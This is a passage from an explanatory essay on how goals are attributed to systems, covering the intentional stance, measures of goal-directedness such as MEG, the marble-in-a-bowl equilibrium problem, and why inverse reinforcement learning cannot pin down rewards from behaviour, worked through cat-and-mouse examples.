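To predict behaviour from a goal, we also have to get the agent's beliefs right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just bad at following a scent. The first mouse has the same goal under both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about its next move.

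The view makes it harder to attribute goals to completely incompetent systems. If a torpedo's corrections are too strong, we can still predict the direction of each turn by supposing that its goal is to hit the ship, though we need to know about its steering to predict that it will miss. If its steering is so faulty that it turns at random, supposing that it has this goal doesn't help us predict anything. An interpretationist should then say that the torpedo doesn't have the goal, even though its builders intended it to hit ships.

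### Dependence on the observer

If a system's goal is whatever best explains its behaviour, we can ask who the explanation has to be best for. Orseau and colleagues accept that whether something counts as an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can use each stance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take the intentional stance to imply, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that we can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether we can separate agents from everything else even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness tells us how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

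Dennett's view avoids a serious problem by allowing a cat to have goals that nobody has observed, since an efficient description of its behaviour can exist even if nobody has thought of it. But Dennett admits that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is something that an observer could in principle recognise.

Dennett also allows two observers to see different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, Brown uses a complicated one and expects few, and both make money. We can treat the thermostat with a candle beside it the same way. "It is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" suits a family that wants to know how warm the house will be, and it is wrong only on the rare occasions when something heats the strip separately.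 "It is trying to keep the strip at 20 degrees" is right more often but less useful to the family. On Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about which goal the thermostat has. But the choice of goal isn't entirely up to the observer, because somebody who bet that the thermostat was trying to keep the room at 30 degrees would lose.

Critics who want a single answer might hope to find it inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a simple version of this idea by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned, but it did no better than guessing. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded in such networks. This evidence is weak because, as they admit, a different kind of program might have succeeded. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points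 into two groups has a goal at all.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, it follows a rule that links what it observes to what it does. If it is an agent, it does what best serves some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Let *A* be the probability that the agent hypothesis gives to the system's actual movements, and *D* the probability that the device hypothesis gives to them. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

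Probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They applied this to a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle follows a rule that sets each move according to the square in front of it and its last move. There are 24 combinations of square and last move, and about 10¹⁴ rules that assign a move to each. Modelled as an agent, the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. *A* and *D* are averages over all the goals and all the rules, respectively.

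We can use their formulas to work out a small example. Suppose the triangle is facing right, with the red balloon eight squares ahead and the other three balloons behind it in the same row. It moves right eight times and reaches the red balloon. If its goal is that balloon, every move was correct. Averaged over all rates of error, the chance of eight correct moves out of eight is 1/9. Red is one of four possible goals, so *A* is about 1/36.

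An observer who thinks the triangle is a device has to learn its rule. This observer gives the first move to the right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on. The seven moves with an empty square ahead have a combined probability of 1/120. The last move is made in a new situation, with a balloon directly ahead, so it has a probability of 1/4. *D* is therefore 1/480, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 93%.

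The answer depends on the observer's starting point. Someone who began by thinking that only one such triangle in ten is an agent would end up about 60% confident that this one is. Both observers agree that the movements favour the agent hypothesis by about 13 to 1, and more evidence would usually bring them closer together. The answer also depends on which rules the observer allows a device to follow. If a device can follow any computer program, it can follow one that simulates an agent. The device hypothesis can then match any agent's behaviour by including a description of such a simulator. The length of that description is fixed, which limits how strongly any behaviour could favour the agent hypothesis.

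Orseau and colleagues found in their experiments that the agent hypothesis described some movements better, while the device hypothesis was better for others. A triangle that changed its goal could still count as an agent, provided it didn't change goals often. Xu and Rivera point out that these tests involved only small grids.

### Better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's policy by supposing that the system pursues a given utility (a score for outcomes).

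We calculate it in three steps:

1. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives us a set of predicted policies, which covers every level of competence from the best possible to the worst.
2. Choose the policy in the set that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Compare its predictions with those of someone who gives every action the same probability.

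In symbols, the MEG of a policy π for a utility *U* is:

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

We take the maximum over all the predicted policies π′. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each one, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is the information it has at the time, and *n* is the number of actions available. E is the average over what the system does when it follows π. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

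Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best predicted policy also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.325. Giving each direction a probability of one half scores log 0.5, or about −0.693, which is about 0.37 nats lower. MacDermott and colleagues work out the results for 80% and 100%, and the same calculation gives the other results in this table.

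| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last two rows matter for goal failure. A mouse that always goes the wrong way scores as high as one that always gets the cheese, because both are equally far from moving at random. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give the first mouse a negative score instead. But we can't tell from either score whether the mouse is avoiding the cheese or trying to reach it and getting the direction wrong. This is an example of a general difficulty in identifying goals from behaviour.

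The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area and each time measured an agent that followed the best possible policy. It scored 37.8 when the area was one square long, 16.8 when it was three and 18.9 when it was four. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

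An observer must also choose which outcomes to measure. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, since we can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. If we leave out something the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard MEG as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness.

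### When the goal is out of reach

Suppose there is no cheese in the maze. The mouse's utility is −1 whatever it does, so all policies achieve the same average, and the most random one goes left and right equally often. If we assume the mouse wants cheese, that is the policy we predict, so the mouse scores zero however carefully it searches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero when a system's decisions have no causal influence on the utility. They regard this as an advantage of the measure, and say that a system can never be goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect.

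That is sensible if we want to avoid saying that a mouse is trying to make the sun rise. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss searches for things that don't exist, but their proof implies that a chemist who spent years looking for coronium would also score zero for the goal of finding it, which is the wrong result. So the missing object is a problem for this measure too, even though interpretationism seemed to have solved that problem.

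Rajcic and Søgaard object that in the maze without cheese, wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They also point out that zero is the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze, so we could just as well say that every behaviour there is equally directed at the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' warning about lack of evidence suggests a better reading, that a score of zero leaves open whether the mouse has the goal of getting cheese. But then MacDermott and colleagues' result doesn't show that the mouse lacks that goal.

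Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They are unsure whether the proof covers this case, since the mouse's choices affect its path. The reasoning still seems to apply because every policy leads to the same utility, so the score should again be zero.

The mouse can still score above zero when the cheese is sometimes missing. Suppose it always smells cheese on one side and goes towards the smell 90% of the time, but the cheese is there in only one trial in a hundred, and the mouse can't tell which. Going towards the smell is still slightly better on average, and multiplying a utility by a constant doesn't change the score, so the mouse still scores 0.37 nats over all the trials. This follows from the definition, though the paper doesn't give this example. If we remove the cheese from that one trial too, the score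 drops to zero although the mouse behaves exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that its goal depends on that one piece of cheese.

We can avoid this result by calculating utility in the world as the mouse takes it to be. If the mouse treats the smell as a sign of cheese, going towards the smell is the better choice in its model of the maze, and the mouse scores 0.37 nats even if there has never been any cheese. This changes MacDermott and colleagues' definition, which uses the actual environment. Orseau and colleagues already allow an agent's model of its environment to be imperfect. Suppose someone removes the red balloon before the triangle sets off, and the triangle makes the same eight moves to the right. Their formulas give a probability well under 1% that the triangle is an agent if we assume that an agent would know the balloon had gone, but about 82% if we assume that an agent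 would still expect to find it there.

One drawback of the change is that we now have to work out the triangle's beliefs as well as its goal. Its eight moves are equally consistent with wanting the red balloon and thinking it is ahead, and with wanting the green balloon and wrongly thinking that the green one is ahead. To choose between these explanations, we need other evidence, such as whether the triangle had seen the red balloon there earlier. An interpretationist should expect this, because Dennett's stance always involved attributing beliefs and desires together.

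The same change helps with the search for two fifth powers whose sum is also a fifth power. In the actual world no pair of numbers works, so testing a new pair is no better than retesting an old one. In a model where every untested pair has some chance of working, it is better to test new pairs, as the program does. The program may not represent those chances, but an interpretationist will say that it doesn't need to, as long as we predict its behaviour better by supposing that it treats each new pair as a possible answer.

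## Which systems have goals at all: the marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if flicked up the side, it rolls back. Because it reaches the same place from different starting points and after different disturbances, it is plastic and persistent with respect to being at the bottom. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there. The difficulty is now to say whether the system has a goal at all, rather than which goal it has, as it was with cats and missiles. Accounts of goals differ on this even when nothing goes wrong.

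Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. An equilibrium system tends towards a steady state. This may be rest, as when air resistance slows a pendulum to a stop, or a regular cycle, as in an imaginary frictionless pendulum that swings for ever. Some equilibrium systems seem to have goals, such as the one that keeps mammalian blood at about 90% water. But nearly all equilibrium systems pass the tests of plasticity and persistence. Nagel recognized this, and thought that if marbles and pendulums counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to almost every process and would be superfluous.

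### Nagel's governor

Nagel's formal analysis already required a system's variables to be independent of one another. In 1977 he illustrated this with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve, so the engine slows down. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. Nagel pointed out that if we disconnect the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. No law of nature connects the two, and one compensates for the other only because somebody has joined the parts.

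The forces on the marble don't seem independent in this way. If we hold the marble two centimetres up the side, gravity and the slope of the bowl determine how strongly it is pulled back. Nagel concluded that the governed engine is goal-directed and the marble isn't.

### Bedau's pendulums

Nagel did not make it clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tries several possibilities. One is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an idealised pendulum, which only gravity governs. But a pendulum hung from a rubber band meets the condition, because the band's length changes with the temperature, which we can't work out from gravity. So does a pendulum hung from a balloon, because changes in air pressure move the balloon up and down, and this slightly varies the pull of gravity on the bob. Neither has any more of a goal than a pendulum on a string.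 Most real pendulums would also meet the condition, because things like air resistance affect them.

A defender of Nagel can reply that temperature and air pressure do nothing to bring the bob back. Perhaps a goal-directed system needs two independent *restoring* forces, just as the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the blood's water content. Bedau answers with a steel bob that swings above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism pull this bob back independently, but adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal.

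Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude Nagel's own biological example along with the marble. Gravity and the magnet are not coordinated, but neither are the kidneys and the muscles, which each respond to the amount of water in the blood and not directly to each other.

Another possible requirement is that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes any working heating system, since how much heat the boiler produces depends on how much the house is losing. After Woodfield criticised his earlier view, Nagel made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. The governor is an example, because the balance between the engine's speed and the steam supply disappears when we take the system apart.

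Bedau applies the same test to the bowl. If we shatter it or slice off its sides, nothing brings a displaced marble back. The bowl's structure therefore helped produce the balance, so the marble passes the test. This is the most damaging of Bedau's counterexamples because it uses Nagel's own illustration against him. Once the governor is connected, the laws of mechanics determine its response as strictly as they determine the marble's response in an intact bowl.

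The last proposal, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by describing an absurdly complicated pendulum that he thinks still has no goal. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The whole thing hangs from the bob of another pendulum, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber band.

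This reply is less convincing than the shattered bowl. The traffic changes the rubber band's length but doesn't respond to the bob's position, so most of the complexity lies outside the route from disturbance to correction. Suppose we moved the complexity onto that route by adding a sensor that detects when the bob has drifted left and switches on a magnet to pull it right. The pendulum would then be something like a thermostat, and it would no longer be obvious that it had no goal.

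A reductionist could therefore require negative feedback, as Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested, since the marble receives no signals from the bottom of the bowl. Tugby notes that this condition excludes marbles and pendulums, and sees feedback as one mechanism that can provide the independence Nagel wanted. The marble also differs physically from a thermostat. It returns using energy it gained when somebody pushed it up the side, whereas a thermostat's metal strip controls a heater with its own energy supply. Bedau says accounts based on feedback face similar problems, but none of his pendulums has a sensor that controls a separate source of energy.

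But requiring feedback excludes too much, including the boiler that responds to the weather before the rooms have cooled. We could require only a sensor of some kind, but responding to temperature can't be enough to make something a sensor, since the rubber band does that too. We would have to explain what else makes something a sensor without saying what it is for.

### Benefit as the missing ingredient

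Bedau rejects the view that a system's goal-directedness depends on our interest in the state it maintains, because this would mean that there were no goals before there were people and that undiscovered organisms have none now. It would also mean that someone who cared enough about the marble could give it a goal.

Bedau's own explanation is that the marble's behaviour doesn't benefit anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine. In Bedau's sense, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, whatever value others place on it. Water is good for a plant because it helps the plant flourish. A steady flow of water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

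To test the diagnosis, Bedau adds a benefit without changing the physics. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The marble moves as before, but it is now part of something goal-directed. He argues that this can't be due to the greater complexity of the whole, since a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

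The examples show that a benefit can give the marble a *function*, but it is less clear that they show anything about goals. The animal has the goal of keeping its balance, and the marble contributes to it. A coat peg also contributes to people's goals without having any of its own. So we can accept everything Bedau says about the organ and still not know why the animal has a goal and the marble doesn't.

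Weapons are a harder test. Suppose a missile hits an aircraft a day after a ceasefire, and its success is bad for everyone, including the country that launched it. It still had the goal of hitting the aircraft. Bedau allows for this by adding that a goal-directed system need not be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. The missile's builders presumably did. But nobody believed or intended that it would be of value for the missile with the faulty sensor to fly round hills and reach factory chimneys. Bedau offers his condition as a necessary one, so he has to deny that this missile has the goal of reaching chimneys. Appealing to what people intended also means that the account is no longer reductive, although Bedau is willing to accept that his view may depart from naturalism.

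Goals that harm somebody else are easier to explain. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1950 example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a human driver. The goal is terrible for the man, but the driver or whoever built the mechanism may expect to gain from it.

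Goals that harm the one who pursues them are harder to explain by their benefits. A smoker may go out at midnight for cigarettes while believing that they will do him no good. Counting the satisfaction of his craving as a benefit doesn't help, because then anyone who gets what they want benefits simply because they wanted it, and we can't use that benefit to explain what makes it their goal.

### Barely goal-directed

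The opposite reply is to accept that the marble has a goal. Tugby wonders why a reductionist shouldn't do so, given that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. The marble returns to the bottom only while it stays inside the bowl, so it is much less goal-directed than a homing missile, which can compensate for many more changes. He suspects Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed. In 1950 they seemed willing to count a magnetic compass as goal-directed, and even a roulette wheel if weighted so that it tended to stop in the same place.

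Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, defends this reply. He considers the marble "barely" teleological, a falling rock even less so because it has almost no ability to leave its path and return to it, and a torpedo much more so. He follows the biologist Daniel McShea in holding that marbles seem to lack goals mainly because we understand them so well. Nagel conceded that before Newton a pendulum's behaviour might well have counted as goal-directed. This concession is awkward if goal-directedness is a property of the system, as Nagel held, because Newton's laws didn't change how pendulums behave. Babcock imagines that scientists discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes search for food. The microbes would seem more mechanical to us, but they would be just as persistent and plastic as before.

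This answers Nagel's complaint that the term would be superfluous. Everything has a temperature, but it is still useful to know which things are hot. Bedau has a better objection, that broken systems would have the wrong goals. Suppose the heating in a house fails in January. The house cools to the outdoor temperature, and if visitors warm it up, it cools again after they leave. It is now an equilibrium system that persistently returns to the outdoor temperature. If that is enough for a goal, the heating hasn't failed to keep the house at 20 degrees, because the house has a new goal and is achieving it. Babcock could say that the house is now only barely goal-directed, but this doesn't explain why we think something has gone wrong.

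### Guidance from a surrounding field

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain what they think the marble has in common with organisms and machines. On their view, which they call field theory, a goal-directed entity is a small thing inside a larger "field" that guides it. For example, the sound that spreads out from a ship guides a torpedo. The torpedo is persistent because the field is present wherever it strays and can redirect it after a disturbance. It is also plastic because it can enter the field at any point.

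Fields in this sense can be very large. A dung beetle rolls its ball away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles don't steal it, and at night it keeps its course by the Milky Way. Fields can also be inside an organism. In a fruit fly embryo, chemical gradients that span many cells guide what each cell becomes. These gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cells they guide, and McShea and Babcock hold that the guiding field is always external to the thing it guides. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow because nothing outside it corrects it, while a watch that receives a signal from a phone can correct itself.

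On this theory, the bowl and the marble have the simplest structure a goal-directed system can have. A uniform object moves in a gravitational field, and nothing inside it matters. The beetle has many hierarchies, each with several levels of parts within parts, for steering around obstacles, finding mates and regulating its body. McShea and Babcock therefore regard it as far more goal-directed than the marble.

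Babcock suggests a different scale in his 2023 paper, where the degree of goal-directedness depends on how far something can stray and still recover. A marble in a deep bowl with high sides can recover from much harder knocks than a marble in a saucer, so it is more goal-directed on Babcock's scale. But its structure is just as simple, so the deeper bowl makes no difference on the previous scale.

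Field theory also has difficulty with goals whose objects don't exist. Chemists looked for coronium, an element that does not exist, so no field from it could have guided them. McShea and Babcock suggest that neural fields may be involved in wants and intentions, so a field in the chemist's brain might do the guiding. We would then need to know what made it a field for finding coronium, and the shape of a gradient is unlikely to explain that.

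### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose a way to measure these degrees. Persistence is how much more often something moves towards its goal than it would by chance:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would do so. On an open line *R* is 0.5, so something that makes 70 of its 100 moves towards the goal has a persistence of 0.4. If a wall or a corner makes a random move more likely to go towards the goal, *R* is higher and the persistence for the same 70 moves is lower.

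Plasticity is 1/*S*, where *S* is how much longer the path becomes for each extra unit of starting distance. Something that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. If starting a centimetre further away adds two centimetres to the path, the score is 0.5.

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to *E. coli*, using recordings of cells in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical attractant increased towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, turn at random, and swim again, with longer runs when the concentration is rising. In most of the channel their persistence was about 0.04, meaning roughly 52 moves in 100 were in the right direction. To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea chose a finishing line and considered the bacteria that reached it. The score was 0.71 for one line and 0.50 for another, closer to the source.

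In the other experiment, a person used one fingertip to search a metal plate for a hidden heat source. The plate had a 17-by-9 grid of points about 2.5 centimetres apart. Over 40 runs, the person began to feel the warmth at an average distance of 3.9 units. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 units, and was significantly higher where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only about 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against concluding that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the two tasks were so different.

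These results show that persistence and plasticity can vary separately, so goal-directedness may not be a single quantity. They don't measure how much anyone *has* a goal. The person was looking for the heat source as much from ten units away as from two, but at ten had no warmth to follow. The bacteria that never reached the finishing line didn't affect the plasticity score, so this measure leaves out failure, as do the definitions it comes from.

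We also can't use the measures to decide whether the marble has a goal. If we fill the bowl with honey, the marble creeps straight down to the bottom. Every move is towards the goal, so it scores a perfect 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacteria. If we instead treated gravity as an outside influence and corrected for it, as Lee and McShea do for walls, a random move would always be downwards, *R* would be 1, and persistence would be undefined. But to choose whether to correct for gravity, we would first have to know whether it is guiding the marble to its goal or just pushing it about, which is what we wanted to find out. Lee and McShea don't claim to settle this. They intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no minimum score.

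### Where each account draws the line

| Account | Does the marble have a goal? | Does a thermostat? |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity and persistence alone | Yes, to a small degree | Yes |
| Field theory | Yes, to a small degree | Yes |
| Benefit | No, unless it benefits something | Yes, because it benefits its users |
| Inner representation | No | Yes, if its setting represents a temperature |
| Selected effects | No | Yes, if a designer's choices count as selection |
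| Powers of organised systems | Unclear | Yes |
| Interpretationism | No | Borderline |

The representational account most clearly rules out the marble having a goal, since nothing in the bowl stores a standard that the marble's position could match. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* applies a similar idea to machines. It distinguishes a behavioural understanding, which uses the intentional stance to predict what an agent will do, from an understanding of how the agent represents and uses its goal.

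Selected-effects accounts exclude the marble because nothing selected it for rolling downhill, but rocks on a beach are a harder case. When waves grind the rocks together, the harder ones last longer. This resembles natural selection for hardness, so hardness may count as having a function. Babcock reports Garson's reply that selection requires a population, and that rocks on a beach interact too little to form one. Pierrick Bourrat objected that two plants at the edge of a desert may not interact either, yet a drought can still select between them. Babcock accepts that the rocks' hardness has a function. If he is right, an account based on selection doesn't confine functions to living things and their products.

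On Tugby's theory, the marble's powers are directed at an end, because all powers are. Whether that end is a goal depends on whether a marble in a bowl is an organised system. Tugby counts thermostats as organised systems and is open to counting the water cycle, so he could not easily exclude the marble just because it isn't alive or because nobody designed it. He leaves the question to his readers.

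An interpretationist can deny that the marble has a goal without mentioning its structure. We predict its path better from gravity and the shape of the bowl than by attributing to it a desire to be at the bottom. On Dennett's version, this was already true in Aristotle's time, before anyone knew the law of gravity. If we instead make goals depend on what a particular observer knows, the marble could have a goal for Aristotle but not for Newton.

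This disagreement is partly about words, since everyone agrees that the marble will roll back without planning a route. But whether we say it has a goal also affects what we can say about functions. If functions are contributions to goals and the marble has a goal, then the sides of the bowl have the function of returning it to the bottom, even if the bowl is a hollow in a rock that nobody has ever seen. Nagel could then no longer say that biologists use functional explanations more than physicists do because biologists study more goal-directed systems.

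A generous definition may be useful for research into the origin of life. McShea and Babcock argue that it lets us look for intermediate cases between a marble and a microbe, and that anyone who restricts goals to living things must explain why goals and life began at the same moment. The definition is less useful for warning us about dangerous systems. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure goal-directedness partly because many concerns about harm from AI depend on it, and having a goal in the sense that a marble does would not by itself make a system concerning.

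The choice also affects what failure means. Suppose the marble sticks to chewing gum halfway down the side. If its goal was to reach the bottom, it has failed, but this seems to mean only that it would have gone further without the gum. When a thermostat leaves a room freezing because someone is holding a candle beside it, most of us want to make the stronger claim that it has got the temperature wrong. A definition broad enough to include the marble doesn't explain why the thermostat has got something wrong and the marble hasn't.

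## How far behaviour can identify a goal

Philosophers who disagree about the marble mostly agree that a cat has goals, but disagree about whether its behaviour could ever settle which goals it has. Computer scientists study a mathematical version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, we start with the behaviour and try to infer the reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse.

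For the cat at the mousehole, a reward function might give 1 point for a mouse and 0 for anything else. The cat's policy specifies what the cat would do in every situation, including ones that never arise. The planner is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy. We have to consider it separately because a cat that wants a mouse might go after it skilfully, clumsily or in a way that makes a catch less likely.

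### Ten choices between a mouse and a bowl of cream

Suppose we don't know whether the cat wants a mouse or cream, and we watch it when neither is within reach. Nothing it does will get it either one, so all its actions are equally good whichever it wants. If its choices depend only on how good its options are, it is just as likely to sit, wash or sleep under one goal as under the other. By Bayes' rule, we multiply our initial odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so watching the cat leaves the odds unchanged. We could object that a cat crouching at a mousehole expects a mouse to come out, which would make crouching a better choice for a cat that wants one, but this objection relies on a claim about what the cat believes.

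Now suppose we offer the cat a mouse and a bowl of cream ten times, and it takes the mouse eight times. To learn anything from this, we have to assume something about how it chooses. Researchers often assume a softmax rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain:

Probability of an option = e^(*β* × its reward) / sum of e^(*β* × reward) over all the options

The number *β* measures how strongly reward influences the choice. When *β* is 0 the cat chooses at random, and when it is very large the cat nearly always takes the better option. Suppose *β* is 2 and the item the cat wants is worth 1 point. The cat is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely to take that item as the other one. Each time it takes the mouse, this multiplies the odds that it wants a mouse rather than cream by e², and each time it takes the cream, this divides them by e². After eight mice and two bowls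 of cream, the odds have risen by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000.

| What the cat wants | Strength (*β*) | Chance of taking the mouse | How likely the ten choices are, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 2 | 88% | Equally likely |
| Either | 0 | 50% | About 5 times less likely |
| Cream | 2 | 12% | About 163,000 times less likely |
| Cream | −2 | 88% | Equally likely |

The perverse cat in the last row wants cream but tends to choose whichever option is worse for it, so it takes the mouse 88% of the time. This account fits the evidence exactly as well as one in which the cat wants a mouse and chooses sensibly.

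The ten choices give us no reason to dismiss the perverse cat, even though we would normally think it absurd. Suppose we initially think that mice and cream are equally likely goals and that one cat in a thousand is perverse. After the ten choices, the odds that the cat wants a mouse are about 993 to 1. Repeating the same choice can never raise them above 999 to 1, a limit set entirely by our initial opinion about how common perverse cats are.

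Adding a third option, such as a cushion, would help a little. A perverse cat that wants cream would take the cushion as often as the mouse, while a sensible cat that wants a mouse would mostly take the mouse. But a perverse cat that only wants to avoid mice would still behave exactly like the sensible cat. In general, if we reverse both the goal and the way of choosing, the behaviour stays the same.

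### The reward of zero

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed a simpler form of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent behaves optimally, which rules out perverse planners, but many reward functions still fit any given policy. The most extreme example is a reward of zero for everything. Every policy is optimal for this reward because no policy can earn more than any other, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

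Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. The zero reward does badly by this standard because it makes every policy equally good. The preference is sensible, but it is a heuristic for choosing among reward functions that all fit the evidence.

The softmax rule excludes the zero reward in a different way, because it implies a cat that cares about nothing would take the mouse only half the time. We can learn more from a cat that makes some mistakes than from one that makes none. If the cat always took the mouse and we assumed it always chose the best option, we could conclude only that it wanted the mouse at least as much as the cream. If it takes the mouse 88% of the time and we know *β* is 2, we can work out that the mouse is worth 1 point more than the cream. But we have to know *β*, because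 a cat with a *β* of 1 and a preference worth 2 points would make the same choices.

### Differences in reward that never show

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the agent chooses. A reward function is partially identifiable if the data exclude some alternatives to it but not all. The paper shows that two kinds of change never affect the policy of an agent that follows the softmax rule, based on the total reward it can expect over time.

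Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. It gives the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back later. Suppose a cat's rewards lose 10% of their value with each step into the future. We give the cat 9 points for going to the fridge and take away 10 when it leaves on the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it counts as 9 when the cat sets out, so the detour gains the cat nothing. If the cat stays at the fridge forever, we take away 1 point at every step, and those losses, discounted in the same way, also add up to 9. The new reward function makes it look as though the cat likes the fridge, but it gives the cat no extra reason to go there or to stay away.

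The other change, which has more to do with failure, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose the cat catches the mouse on three of every four pounces. Pouncing is worth 0.75 points on average if a catch is worth 1 point and a miss nothing, but also if a catch is worth nothing and a miss 3 points. A cat that wants to catch mice and a cat that wants to miss them would therefore pounce equally often. Ehring's bird of prey, which usually wounds its victims without killing them, presents the same difficulty if the bird has only one way to strike.

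Skalse and colleagues point out that this sort of ambiguity is often harmless. If we only want to predict how often the cat will pounce in this kitchen, either reward function will do. But if the floor is wet and the cat catches only one mouse in four, pouncing is worth 0.25 points to a cat that wants to catch mice and 2.25 to one that wants to miss them. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different results in a new environment, evidence from the old one may put no limit on what those actions are worth there. They note that this strong result depends on letting rewards vary with how an action turns out.

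*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these findings to much more general sets of situations and actions, including infinite ones, for a fixed environment. It finds that behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the basic result partly to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002. Economists face the same problem when they try to infer people's preferences from what they buy or where they work.

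### Moving the cat to another kitchen

We can make progress by watching the cat on both floors to see whether it pounces more or less often on the wet one, where it is likely to miss. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that follow a version of the softmax rule.

Behaviour in a single environment doesn't fully determine the reward function. Suppose a cat can be in five places in a kitchen and can do three things in each. The reward function then contains 15 numbers, one for each action in each place. The policy gives us only ten independent numbers, two for each place, because the probabilities of the three actions have to add up to 1. That leaves five numbers free, one for each place, which represent how good it is for the cat to be there in the long run. Whatever values we choose for them,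 we can find a reward function that fits the policy.

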